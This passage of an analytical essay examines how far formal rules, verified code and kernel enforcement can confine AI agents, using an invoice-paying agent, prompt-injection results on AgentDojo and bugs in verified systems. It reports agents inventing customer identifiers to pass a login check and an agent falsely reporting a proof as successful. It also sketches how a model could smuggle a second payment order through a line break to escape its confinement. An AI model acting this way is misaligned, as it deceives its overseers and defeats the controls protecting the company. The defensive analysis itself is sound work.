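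An accurate register does not prevent every wrong payment either. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a similar rule on AgentDojo's banking tasks, allowing payments only to people the user had named or the account had paid before. No money reached the attacker in 288 trials. In eight of them, however, the agent responded to the attacker's demand for a payment by instead paying someone the account had paid before. The rule allowed these payments, although the customer had no reason to make them.

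### What rules about the source of data leave open

CaMeL and similar systems can restrict who gets paid by tracking where each value came from. They stop most of the attacks that Alhindi's permissions allow, but their labels cannot detect some of the remaining harm.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built an agent in LLMbda, a small programming language. They proved in Lean, roughly, that untrusted data cannot influence trusted decisions unless the program explicitly marks the data as trusted (*endorses* it). Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

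The agent did what the user had asked. Removing endorsement stops the attack but also blocks some legitimate payments. When Garby and colleagues removed it, one model completed 30 of 48 tasks instead of 36, and another completed 26 instead of 31. A label shows that an account number came from a file, not whether the file's author was honest, so if the user tells the agent to follow the file, whoever controls the file chooses the payee.

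Garby and colleagues report that four systems "converge on the same residue", but their account describes two different cases. In the first, the user lets a document determine a payment. CaMeL's developers encountered this kind of payment and treated it as outside the threats they meant to stop. In the second, any harm comes from words that the agent passes on. Recorded attacks on CaMeL, TACIT and another system, FIDES, include some in which the agent merely quoted a planted hotel review.

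Near-perfect scores on this benchmark can also make the rules look better than they are. Garby and colleagues sorted its 144 combinations of banking task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that the user's task would never include, so planning before reading untrusted data was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the task's own calls could be enough for the attack. Alhindi's hostile script got through in 46 banking cases. By either count, the real test of a policy is the roughly one-third of these attacks that need only what the task itself needs.

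### Turning written policies into formal ones

Translating a written policy into a formal one can introduce errors, as happened with the airline policies translated for FORGE. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language were correct. We can infer little about agents' policies from these figures.

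It comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of toy planning problems, such as stacking blocks or moving balls with a robot. The model had to describe a starting position and a goal, and it wrote no safety rules. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 96.1% were valid in form and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. According to Dantas and colleagues, the higher figure of 34.2% is from the best model trained specially for the task.

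The benchmark had faults. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tested two newer models, Haiku and Sonnet, on 100 of the benchmark's problems about robots painting floor tiles. Bugs in the benchmark had corrupted the English text of 58 of these problems, and neither model solved any of those. Of the other 42, Haiku solved 22 and Sonnet solved 40. Floor-tile problems make up 39% of the test set, so the same bugs may have lowered GPT-4o's score too.

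Newer systems do much better on other kinds of translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), a system that generates several translations and chooses among them succeeded 89.7% of the time with one model and 75.7% with another. It did worse when the English statement was wrong, because the models tended to write something that looked valid instead. That could be a problem for a company with a mistaken policy, since a translation that repairs the mistake hides it from the people who should correct it.

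There is less evidence about agents' policies. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate agents' instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules. They measured how much of the original text the rules covered, but a rule can cover a sentence and still misstate it.

Yu and colleagues looked directly for such mistakes. They had a model extract rules five times from each of two customer-service policies in τ²-bench, the airline's and the shop's, then checked every candidate rule against the list of available tools.

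| Defect in the extracted rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Shop (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's approval just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| Depends on a detail that the tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that nothing in the system can meet | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
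| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

For example, the shop's policy requires agents to identify a customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have got past the first step. Errors like this are annoying, but a company would notice them at once.

A mistake that makes a rule too permissive is harder to notice. In the AgentDojo version of the system, a prohibition has no effect if it checks a field that the tool doesn't have. One rule for the Slack tasks checked a field called `recipient`, which some of the tools it was supposed to guard lacked, and attackers' actions went through in 15 of 105 trials. After the rule was changed to check the right fields, none did, but the stricter rule also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1%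 to 14.3%.

A translation can reverse a rule's meaning. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The extracted rule instead prohibited payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests that agents had made while completing their tasks correctly.

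After these repairs, the rules cut the share of the airline agent's record changes that violated policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the shop agent's from 30.8% to 6.9%. But 21 of the shop agent's 40 remaining violations concerned two clauses that the system had never turned into rules. One limits where refunds may go, and the other prohibits exchanging an item for an identical one. Yu and colleagues' hand-written checklist for counting violations had missed the same breaches. When they found the omission in an audit, the shop agent's measured violation rate with the rules in force rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

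### When the written policy is wrong

A perfect translation still preserves any mistake in the original. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, separate the policy an organisation has written, π_spec, from the one it actually wants, π_req. The gap between them is the set of situations σ and actions a for which the two give different answers:

Gap = { (σ, a) : π_spec(σ, a) ≠ π_req(σ, a) }

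Choi and colleagues found three kinds of gap in the same airline and shop policies:

- **Unclear scope.** The airline offers insured customers a refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons. Agents took these as the only valid reasons, though they were meant as examples.
- **A missing exception.** The shop allows exchanges only for a different version of a product, which leaves no way to replace a broken item with an identical one.
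- **A false condition.** The airline offers compensation to customers who complain of a delay *and* want to change or cancel their flight, though it meant to compensate anyone who was delayed.

Agents that followed the written policy were "compliant but wrong" where the policy had gaps. Gemini 3 Pro completed 66% of the original airline tasks but only 1% of new tasks built around those gaps. When developers explained each failure and the agent stored corrected rules, its success on the new tasks rose to 74%. With clarifications written by people in advance, it reached 90%. But after learning from one correction that insurance covered more than health and weather, the agent approved a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused, and it needed another correction.

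The score is near zero partly because Choi and colleagues chose the gaps by looking for tasks that four leading models consistently failed. They also had no real airline to consult about its requirements, so they used cases where the benchmark's answer key contradicted its written policy and treated the answer key as the true requirement. Others have treated some of these contradictions as mistakes in the answer key and corrected it.

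The two studies disagree about what the shop's exchange policy allows. Yu and colleagues count exchanging an item for an identical one as a violation, while Choi and colleagues count it as correct when the item is defective. Both readings are reasonable, and no proof could settle which one is the shop's policy, so someone with authority over that policy would have to decide.

The gaps in Choi and colleagues' examples make agents refuse too much, so customers complain. An attacker would look for the opposite kind of gap, where the written policy permits something the company would have refused. The company may not notice such a gap until someone exploits it.

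### Harms that no rule about actions can express

Most of these rules apply to one action at a time, so an agent may cause the same harm in another way. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customers' transactions in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some invented customer identifiers to get past a login check. This is one study, and the airline agents in the tests of FORGE and NOMOS completed more tasks with enforcement than without it. The result therefore probably depends heavily on the rules and on what happens after a refusal.

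Deception is harder to prohibit. Suppose the invoice agent sends its manager the message "I checked the new account with the supplier." The message is useful if the agent did check, but otherwise it is a lie that could cost the company a large payment. The tool, the recipient and the words are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the action must allow both or forbid both.

Something similar happened in the SPARK project, when the agent told the prover to assume what it could not prove and then reported success. The agent was supposed to send a report, and the fault was in what the report claimed. Yu and colleagues met the same limit on AgentDojo's travel tasks, where one attack aimed only to change what the agent told the user. Their system controls tool calls, and they say policies about what an agent may say are outside its scope.

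A company can make its rules cover some of the agent's statements. If the agent has to contact suppliers through a tool that logs every call, the enforcement layer, instead of the agent, can use the log to generate the sentence saying that the account was checked with the supplier. This works for claims about recorded events, but it can't stop an agent from leaving out an important fact, stressing a misleading one or persuading a clerk to do something unwise.

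### What would settle the question

The existing tests probably make rules look better than they would be in practice, because their designers knew a lot about the tasks or attacks when they set the rules. Alhindi took each task's permissions from its model solution. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. They acknowledge that, for three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, several clauses name the attacks' targets. They also revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. The airline and shop policies came with their benchmark and were written without any attack in mind, but Yu and colleagues used them to measure ordinary policy violations, not prompt injection.

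A more informative test would fix the policy before anyone knew the tasks:

1. People who know the job, such as accounts staff, write the policy and decide which tools the agent gets.
2. They freeze both, along with any formal translation.
3. Other people then write ordinary tasks and attacks. The attackers can read the policy.
4. Judges who don't work from the policy decide from the outcome whether anyone suffered harm.

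The most important result would be how often harm occurred even though the agent obeyed every rule. This rate estimates the first term in the union bound, the chance that the specification is not enough to prevent harm. The test should also count the legitimate tasks that the rules prevented, since a policy that forbids every payment would otherwise get a perfect score.

The judges would have to follow events long enough for the harm to appear. Neither of Alhindi's accounts-payable teams paid the attacker during the test, so they would have looked equally safe if judged by the money stolen. They differed only in the register, and the loss would have come with the next invoice.

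Such a test would also have to be large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks cause harm under the rules, the testers would need about 300 independent attacks with no harm, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like those in the test.

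## Whether the unverified code around the proof can be trusted

A correct rule protects the company only if every request reaches the code that enforces the rule and the bank receives exactly the order that code approved. Glue code passes along both the requests and the orders, and usually nobody has proved it correct. Verified servers, compilers and cryptographic libraries also depend on glue code, and researchers have recorded where bugs in these systems turned up.

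### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. In each, several servers hold copies of the same data and must stay in agreement when machines crash or messages go missing. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar stores values under names and is designed to provide *causal consistency*, roughly meaning that a client who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

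The researchers read the source code and specifications, wrote tests, and ran the servers with a fuzzer that repeated packets, cut disk writes short and returned errors from the operating system. They also checked each system for bugs they had found in the others and for bugs already known from unverified systems. The developers confirmed every reported problem but did not consider one of them a bug.

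| System | Glue code | Verification tools | Specification | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in how the systems carried out their protocols and found none. They attribute this to redundancy. Proved code can break its specification only if the code contains a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier hides it, whereas glue code can fail because of a single mistake.

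Proof does seem to have removed protocol bugs, which ordinary systems still have. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, and found protocol bugs in all four. But these made up only 12 of the 555 bugs, or about 2%, while 390 were in storage and management tools. Protocol bugs may be unusually serious, but a proof that covers only the protocol does not address most bugs.

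### A partial read and a duplicated packet

One of Verdi's bugs arose when a client's request arrived in pieces:

1. The client sends its request over TCP, which delivers bytes in the right order but doesn't mark where a message ends.
2. The server calls `recv`, the operating system's function for reading from the network, once and assumes that it now has the whole request.
3. Sometimes only the first part has arrived. The server tries to decode this fragment, which raises an exception and crashes it.

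The fix is to keep reading bytes until the request is complete. The proof did not help because it covered only what the server does once it has a request.

In Chapar, a packet that arrived twice caused the problem. The servers sent each other updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat packets.

1. Client A sets `key` to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and answers by setting `key-effect` to "Reply".
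3. The network delivers a second copy of A's first update to another server.
4. That server checks whether it already has everything the update depends on. For an old update the answer is always yes, so the server applies it again and replaces "Request" with "NA".
5. Client C asks this server for both values and gets "Reply" and "NA". It can see the answer but not the question, which causal consistency forbids.

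Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network. Its developers correctly replied that causal consistency holds as long as communication meets this assumption. But they had also written the code that sent the updates over UDP, which does not guarantee delivery, so in the reference model's terms, M did not match its description.

Nine of the eleven glue bugs made a server crash or hang. That may be tolerable in an enforcement layer, because payments stop when the layer fails if nothing can reach the bank without it. Five bugs, including three of those nine, gave clients wrong results, which is more worrying.

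### The other five bugs, and the study's limits

The verification tools also had glue code, and none of the three bugs found in these tools was in the part of the verifier that checks proofs. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that counts errors, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed and reported any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood. The developers had also shipped the prover with incompatible libraries that made it crash, so a user could run into both bugs at once. In the third bug, interrupting the verifier produced a report that the files had passed.

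One of the two specification bugs was a check in an example client for Chapar that tested a condition that was always true. The other was an omission in IronFleet's specification, which did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. The servers did so anyway, but when the researchers disabled this function by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers said that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

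One of the eleven glue bugs complicates the claim that proved code held up. Verdi's lead server crashed when another server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The crash happened in code generated from proved code, where a function called itself once for each missing request until it ran out of the memory reserved for such calls. Fonseca and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the runtime, because the proof did not cover memory use, but the distinction may not matter to a company whose server has crashed.

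The study can't show how faults divide among everything a proof depends on, because the researchers left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifiers. The clustering in glue code therefore partly reflects where they looked. They also warn against generalising from three systems and 16 bugs. All three were research prototypes with custom-built glue, which had probably been used far less than a bank's payment software. The researchers also built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

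### The CompCert compiler

CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, has had much more scrutiny. Its machine-checked proof shows that the assembly code it produces behaves like the source program, if the source program has no undefined behaviour. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. According to Fonseca and colleagues, Yang's team found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. The other ten compilers averaged at least 31 each. On these figures alone, CompCert looks better but not spectacularly better, though such counts depend on how long people test each compiler.

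Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that CompCert's proof takes for granted and found no problems in the proved parts. Of the bugs they described, two were in the front end, which prepares the source code, and a few others concerned subtle points of meaning in the back ends. Most were in the last step, which expands compact instructions into real ones and prints them as text. These arose because the printing code is tedious to write, the expansions have many special cases, and programmers had to keep descriptions in two files consistent. Ordinary systematic testing would probably have caught many of them.

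Some of these faults were harmless when found. On certain processors, a few instructions overwrote a register (a small storage location inside the processor) that their specification listed as untouched. CompCert kept no long-lived values in those registers, so its output was still correct. But a developer could have added a common optimisation that relied on one of them staying unchanged, and the compiler would then have produced wrong code even though every proof still passed.

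An agent's tools can have the same problem. If somebody describes a tool as read-only when it also writes a log that outsiders can see, the mistake may cause no harm until the company adds a rule that relies on the description.

Monniaux and Boulmé add that academics have put much effort into removing CompCert's dependence on certain axioms and on the program that translates its proved code into runnable OCaml code, although nobody had traced a CompCert bug to either.

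### The dispute over libcrux

The argument about glue code became heated in February 2026. libcrux is a cryptographic library from Cryspen, a company that specialises in formal verification, and hpke-rs is a related library for encrypting messages to a public key. Later texts often attribute both libraries to CE Labs, a spin-off that Cryspen announced in June 2026 (*Announcing CE Labs*).

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications or proofs.

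A counter in hpke-rs shows how simple a bug in glue code can be. The library gives each message a number that must never repeat under the same key. It stored this number in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter would silently return to zero and reuse earlier numbers. With AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, reusing a number lets an attacker forge messages.

Kobeissi objects to the advertising at least as much as to the bugs. *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, quotes Cryspen's claims that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". Kobeissi calls the gap between such claims and what has been proved "verification theatre".

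Answering for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argues that verification was never meant to remove every bug, and that its strength is to let reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts. The main evidence is HACL*, an older cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly from 245,000 lines of verified code, and another 1,800 lines of unverified C connect the result to different platforms. In nine years of use, people twice found errors in the specifications. They more commonly found bugs in the 1,800 unverified lines, for example in code that handles byte order on unusual processors.

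That record is impressive, but Bhargavan, who reports it, helped build the library and doesn't say how many bugs the connecting code had. By his account, the unverified C caused most of the problems even though it was only about 1.3% of the code that HACL* supplied.

Reusing verified code also requires new code to connect it. libcrux wrapped a signature algorithm from HACL* in unverified Rust, and the wrapper repeated a step of key generation that should have happened once. Another bug was in fallback code for processors that lack a particular instruction. Bhargavan admits introducing it and explains that the test machines never ran that code. According to GitLab's advisory, the bug corrupted hashes, leading to incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures.

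Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's company replied with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which describes three. One concerned ML-KEM, which stores some numbers in shortened form. To restore a number x from d bits, the standard requires

⌊(3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The formal specification added 1,664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹. When d is 1 and x is 0, it gives 832, but the right answer is 0. The program itself used the right formula, so users got correct results. Any completed proof that the two agreed would have failed, but the build settings told the checker to accept that part without checking it.

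Another of the three was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit. The build skipped that file's proof by default because it was slow, but Cryspen's documentation listed the file as fully verified. Symbolic Software found no automatic process that ever turned the slow proofs on. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Both statements can be literally true if the automatic run uses the default settings.

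By Kobeissi's classification, none of the 13 vulnerabilities involves properly proved code giving a wrong result, so they don't refute Bhargavan's central claim. Kobeissi is more convincing about what users could learn from the documentation, because a "yes" in a status table means little if nobody has run the proof. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Cryspen sells verification and Symbolic Software sells audits. Relations between them were poor, and Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen blocked its account and rejected its proposed fixes. Even so, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy of Cryspen's advisory, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems.

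Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically. In a later paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), Kobeissi examined gaps in hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for verification.

### The glue code of a confined agent

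The invoice agent needs at least five pieces of glue code, whatever kind of rule confines it.

| Part | What it does | A possible fault | What the fault would void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser of the model's output | Turns the model's text into an action that the enforcement layer can check | It reads an order differently from the bank | The match between the action checked and the action taken |
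| Tool wrappers | Carry out approved actions | One sends the same order twice | Any limit on the number or total of payments |
| Relay to the model | Passes results and refusals back, and records what the model has seen | It leaves an untrusted invoice out of the record, or puts a secret in an error message | Rules about tainted data, or secrecy |
| Launched programs | Do work the agent has started, such as running a script | A script opens its own network connection | Complete mediation |
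| Credential store | Keeps the key that identifies the company to the bank | The agent can read the key | Complete mediation, for everything the key permits |

seL4's proofs cover the kernel and none of these parts, so an agent confined by a verified kernel depends on its glue code too.

Verdi had a kind of fault that a parser or wrapper could also have. Its glue code separated commands with spaces and line breaks, but did not distinguish these from spaces and line breaks in a client's own text. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first, and the server would carry out both.

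Suppose the invoice agent's wrapper writes payment orders to a file, one per line, and the bank reads the file. A model following planted instructions could put a line break and a complete second order in the reference field. The enforcement layer would correctly approve one order to pay a registered supplier, but the bank would read two orders, one of them to pay a thief. The company can prevent this with a format that gives the length of each field before its contents, so that no character inside a field can end it.

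A payment order can be duplicated just as the packet was. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, a wrapper may treat the payment as failed and send it again. Both orders name a registered account, so the register rule still holds, but the company has paid twice. A cap on the day's payments would fail, because the enforcement layer counted only one of them. Giving each payment a unique number that the bank accepts only once would solve this.

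The credential store needs particular care because if the bank key leaked, the agent could bypass all the other checks by sending orders from any program with a network connection. Only the part of the enforcement layer that sends approved payments should be able to use the key, and the model should never see it, even in an error message.

### Effects below the tool boundary

Launched programs are the hardest of the five to control, because the enforcement layer may be able to inspect only the request to start them. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must run its tests before it commits a change with the version-control program Git. A check on tool calls can refuse `git commit`, but if the agent has put that command in a script, the check can inspect only a harmless-looking request to run the script. The same problem arises when the agent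 runs a compiled program, or a program that starts another.

ActPlane enforces rules on an AI agent inside the operating system's kernel. When any process the agent has started runs a program, opens a file or connects to a network, the kernel either checks the rules first or stops the process afterwards if it broke one. The kernel also labels processes and files. A process that reads a file of passwords gets a label that passes to anything it then writes or starts. A rule can stop every labelled process from connecting to the outside.

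The agent may write additional rules for itself, since it often knows which command runs a project's tests, but it cannot weaken rules loaded before it started. Zheng and colleagues include the kernel part of ActPlane and those earlier rules in the trusted base, but not the compiler that translates rules. They argue that compiler bugs could weaken only the agent's own rules. This argument seems too generous if the same compiler translates the earlier rules, because a mistranslated rule might protect nothing.

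Enforcement in the kernel also has gaps. ActPlane checks only the types of event it is configured to monitor. A rule against the program `git` doesn't stop a different program that does the same thing, although that program's file writes and connections still pass through the kernel. Some rules stop a process only after it has acted, which is too late to prevent a payment. ActPlane doesn't examine the contents of files, and it isn't designed to defend against side channels or attacks on the kernel.

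The kernel can monitor almost every route an action can take, but it has little information about what the action means. A connection to the bank looks much the same at that level whether it pays a supplier or a thief. A tool wrapper can identify the payee but misses any action that bypasses it. The invoice agent would be safer with both. The kernel could block all network connections except those from the payment wrapper, and the wrapper could check the register.

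Such a coarse kernel rule would provide much of the effect exclusivity that Moon and Varshney had to assume. Somebody would still have to know where each permitted connection leads, as the shared download service at OpenAI showed.

### Whether cheaper proofs will shrink the glue

If glue code is risky because nobody has proved it correct, cheaper proofs might solve much of the problem. Kleppmann expects cheaper proofs to make verification affordable for far more software. Verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate of 435 lines of C per person-year, few companies would verify a payment wrapper they expect to change next month.

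The cost has since fallen sharply. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, a trade-press report (Smith, 2026), says Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof for the 123 libraries of OSS-Verify, which Anthropic describes in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). OSS-Verify's proofs show only that particular test programs cannot crash, so they are not directly comparable to seL4's.

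The narrower property is still valuable. In *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan estimates that researchers verifying secure internet connections spent 90% of their time proving that C and assembly code used memory safely. AI now does much of this kind of work. Claude's proofs are also about compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source correctly. CompCert's bugs clustered in the last steps of that translation. Cryspen has begun to use AI in its own proofs, starting with a hash function in a version of libcrux for small devices.

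Proofs of this kind would have caught some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. An attempt to prove that Verdi's decoder never crashes, whatever bytes it receives, would have failed because a partial request crashes it. Proving the same property for Chapar would have missed its duplicated packet bug, since no server crashed. To catch that bug, somebody would have had to specify what should happen when an update arrives twice.

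Even a fuller proof would need a description of the network. To verify the code that calls `recv`, Verdi's developers would first have had to specify what `recv` does. They believed that it returned whole requests. If they had written that into the specification, the proof would have succeeded and the server would still have crashed. Extending a proof to cover the glue code creates a new boundary between proved code and something unproved, and people can misunderstand what happens at that boundary too.

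There is some evidence that the new boundary between verified and unverified code can be safer. IronFleet had the fewest unverified parts of the three systems and no bugs in its glue code. Its developers had proved that every message fits into a single packet, which Verdi's developers had wrongly assumed. This is only one system, but it suggests that the benefit comes from stating such limits explicitly as well as from proving them.

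Glue code may also grow faster than proofs can cover it. Suppose each tool wrapper has a 0.2% chance per year of a damaging fault. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of ten wrappers has such a fault is at most 2% per year. If proofs halve the chance for each wrapper but the company, encouraged by this, gives the agent 60 tools, that bound rises to 6%. These figures are invented, but people do tend to give useful agents more tools.

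### Counting faults in confined agents

The bug counts so far come from servers, a compiler and cryptographic libraries. A similar study of confined agents would be much more informative, especially if it avoided the main weakness of Fonseca and colleagues' study. Outside reviewers would need to spend comparable effort on the proved code, each of the five kinds of glue code, and the settings of the underlying operating system. They should examine systems in real use, from several builders.

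For every fault, they would record which guarantee it voids and whether the model could trigger it just by choosing its output. A wrapper that fails when a disk is full is a nuisance, but if a line break in a reference field makes it fail, the model can use that fault to escape its confinement. A more capable model is more likely to find such a fault.

The builders would then prove as much of the glue code as they could within a fixed budget, and new reviewers would search for faults again. If total serious faults fell sharply, the optimists would be right that cheap proofs reduce this risk. If reviewers found about as many as before, now in the descriptions of the network, the bank or the operating system that the expanded proof relies on, the critics' claim that proof only moves the risk would look much stronger. The study should also include a period in which the builders add tools at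 their usual rate, since a system that is safe only until its next update would give a company little protection.

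## Whether the assumptions about the surroundings hold

A confined agent can have the right rules and faultless glue code and still do harm, because its proof takes facts about networks, hardware, data and people for granted. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a standard definition that makes this plain. A component M meets its contract if

⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā

Here ⟦M⟧ is everything the component can do, G contains the behaviours that keep its guarantee, and Ā contains those in which an assumption fails. In the paper's example, an agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, and its contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid information. If the service supplies a wrong limit, the behaviour belongs to Ā, so the agent meets its contract however much it refunds.

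Two security protocols and the seL4 kernel show how this happens in practice.

### An intruder who is also a user

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, which Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978, lets two people confirm over an insecure network that they are talking to each other. Each has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message for them. Once Alice and Bob have each other's keys, they exchange three messages:

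1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number Na, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns Na with a random number of his own, Nb, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice returns Nb, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Na, so Alice concludes that Bob replied. Bob reasons the same way about Nb. In *A Logic of Authentication* (1990), Burrows, Abadi and Needham turned this reasoning into formal rules about what each participant is entitled to believe, and used them to prove the protocol correct.

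Five years later, *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) described an attack by a legitimate user, here called Charlie. The attack starts when Alice chooses to contact him.

1. Alice sends Charlie her name and Na, encrypted for Charlie.
2. Charlie encrypts the same message for Bob and sends it on, so Bob thinks Alice is calling.
3. Bob replies with Na and Nb, encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot read this, so he forwards it to her.
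4. Alice takes it for Charlie's reply and sends him Nb.
5. Charlie sends Nb to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice.

If Bob is a bank that accepts the two numbers as proof of identity, Charlie can ask it to move £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

The proof missed this because, as Meadows explains in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol* (1996), its logic assumes that participants don't divulge secrets, and Charlie divulges Na. Burrows and colleagues had said that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants, but Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), still calls their proof "incorrect". Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends the protocol. The 1978 paper assumed an intruder who controls the network but has no identity on it, and under that assumption the protocol works.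 Paulson is right about what the designers promised, but a bank needs a protocol that works even if some of its customers are thieves.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice, who expects Charlie's name, then rejects the forwarded reply. To test the repair, Lowe modelled an intruder who is also an ordinary user, and a model checker found no attack in a system with one caller and one responder. A proof by hand extended the result to systems of any size. Dishonest insiders are now part of the standard threat model for such protocols.

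Researchers can keep relaxing assumptions in this way. Meadows dropped the assumption that participants can tell a name from a random number, and found another attack on the original protocol. Paulson objects that many published attacks of this type are impossible because the two fields being confused have different lengths. A person therefore has to decide which assumptions are worth doubting, since a proof assistant cannot.

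### A key installed twice

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network secured with the WPA2 standard, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that He, Sundararajan and colleagues analysed this handshake formally in 2005. They proved that the key stays secret.

Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), showed that an attacker could read traffic without learning the key:

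1. When the phone receives the third message, it installs the key and sets its packet counter to the starting value.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key again and resets the counter, so later packets reuse earlier counter values.

With WPA2's usual cipher, the key and counter determine a stream of bits k, which the phone combines with each packet by the exclusive-or operation, ⊕. If packets p₁ and p₂ use the same stream, their encrypted forms c₁ and c₂ satisfy

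c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

An attacker who can guess one packet can therefore compute the other. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal methods company Galois, describes the result as a total loss of the privacy that WPA2 tries to guarantee.

None of this contradicted the 2005 proof. According to Vanhoef's slides for a Wi-Fi industry meeting (2017), the proof established that the negotiated key is secret. Its model did not include the moment when a phone installs the key. Concluding that the traffic is private required the further assumption that a phone never restarts the counter for a key already in use. The problem was worse in some software, such as Android 6, where repeating the third message led the phone to install an all-zero key.

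In *Release the Kraken* (2018), Vanhoef and Piessens reported that the first patches did not fully solve the problem, because attackers could still force devices to reinstall the keys for group traffic by combining the handshake with messages from a power-saving mode. They called for formal models of the Wi-Fi standard, which runs to more than 3,000 pages.

In 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* presented the first model detailed enough to detect these attacks. The model includes the power-saving mode and lets the attacker exploit repeated counter values. The attacks appeared in the model when the researchers removed the patches, and with suitable patches they proved that the keys stay secret and that each side has authenticated the other. The work took about 12 person-months. Reproducing the known attacks is good evidence that the model covers the assumption that failed, but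 it can't reveal an omission that nobody has exploited yet.

### The hardware beneath seL4

seL4's proofs show that a program can change only what its capabilities allow (integrity) and learn only what they let it read (confidentiality). Alhindi notes their limits: they hold only for the set-ups that somebody has verified, they take it for granted that the processor and the start-up process work properly, and they leave out timing channels.

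Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, made the last exclusion urgent. Modern processors save time by running instructions before determining whether a program should execute them. If it should not, they discard the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can find these traces by timing later reads and use them to work out secret data. On many processors, Meltdown let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory.

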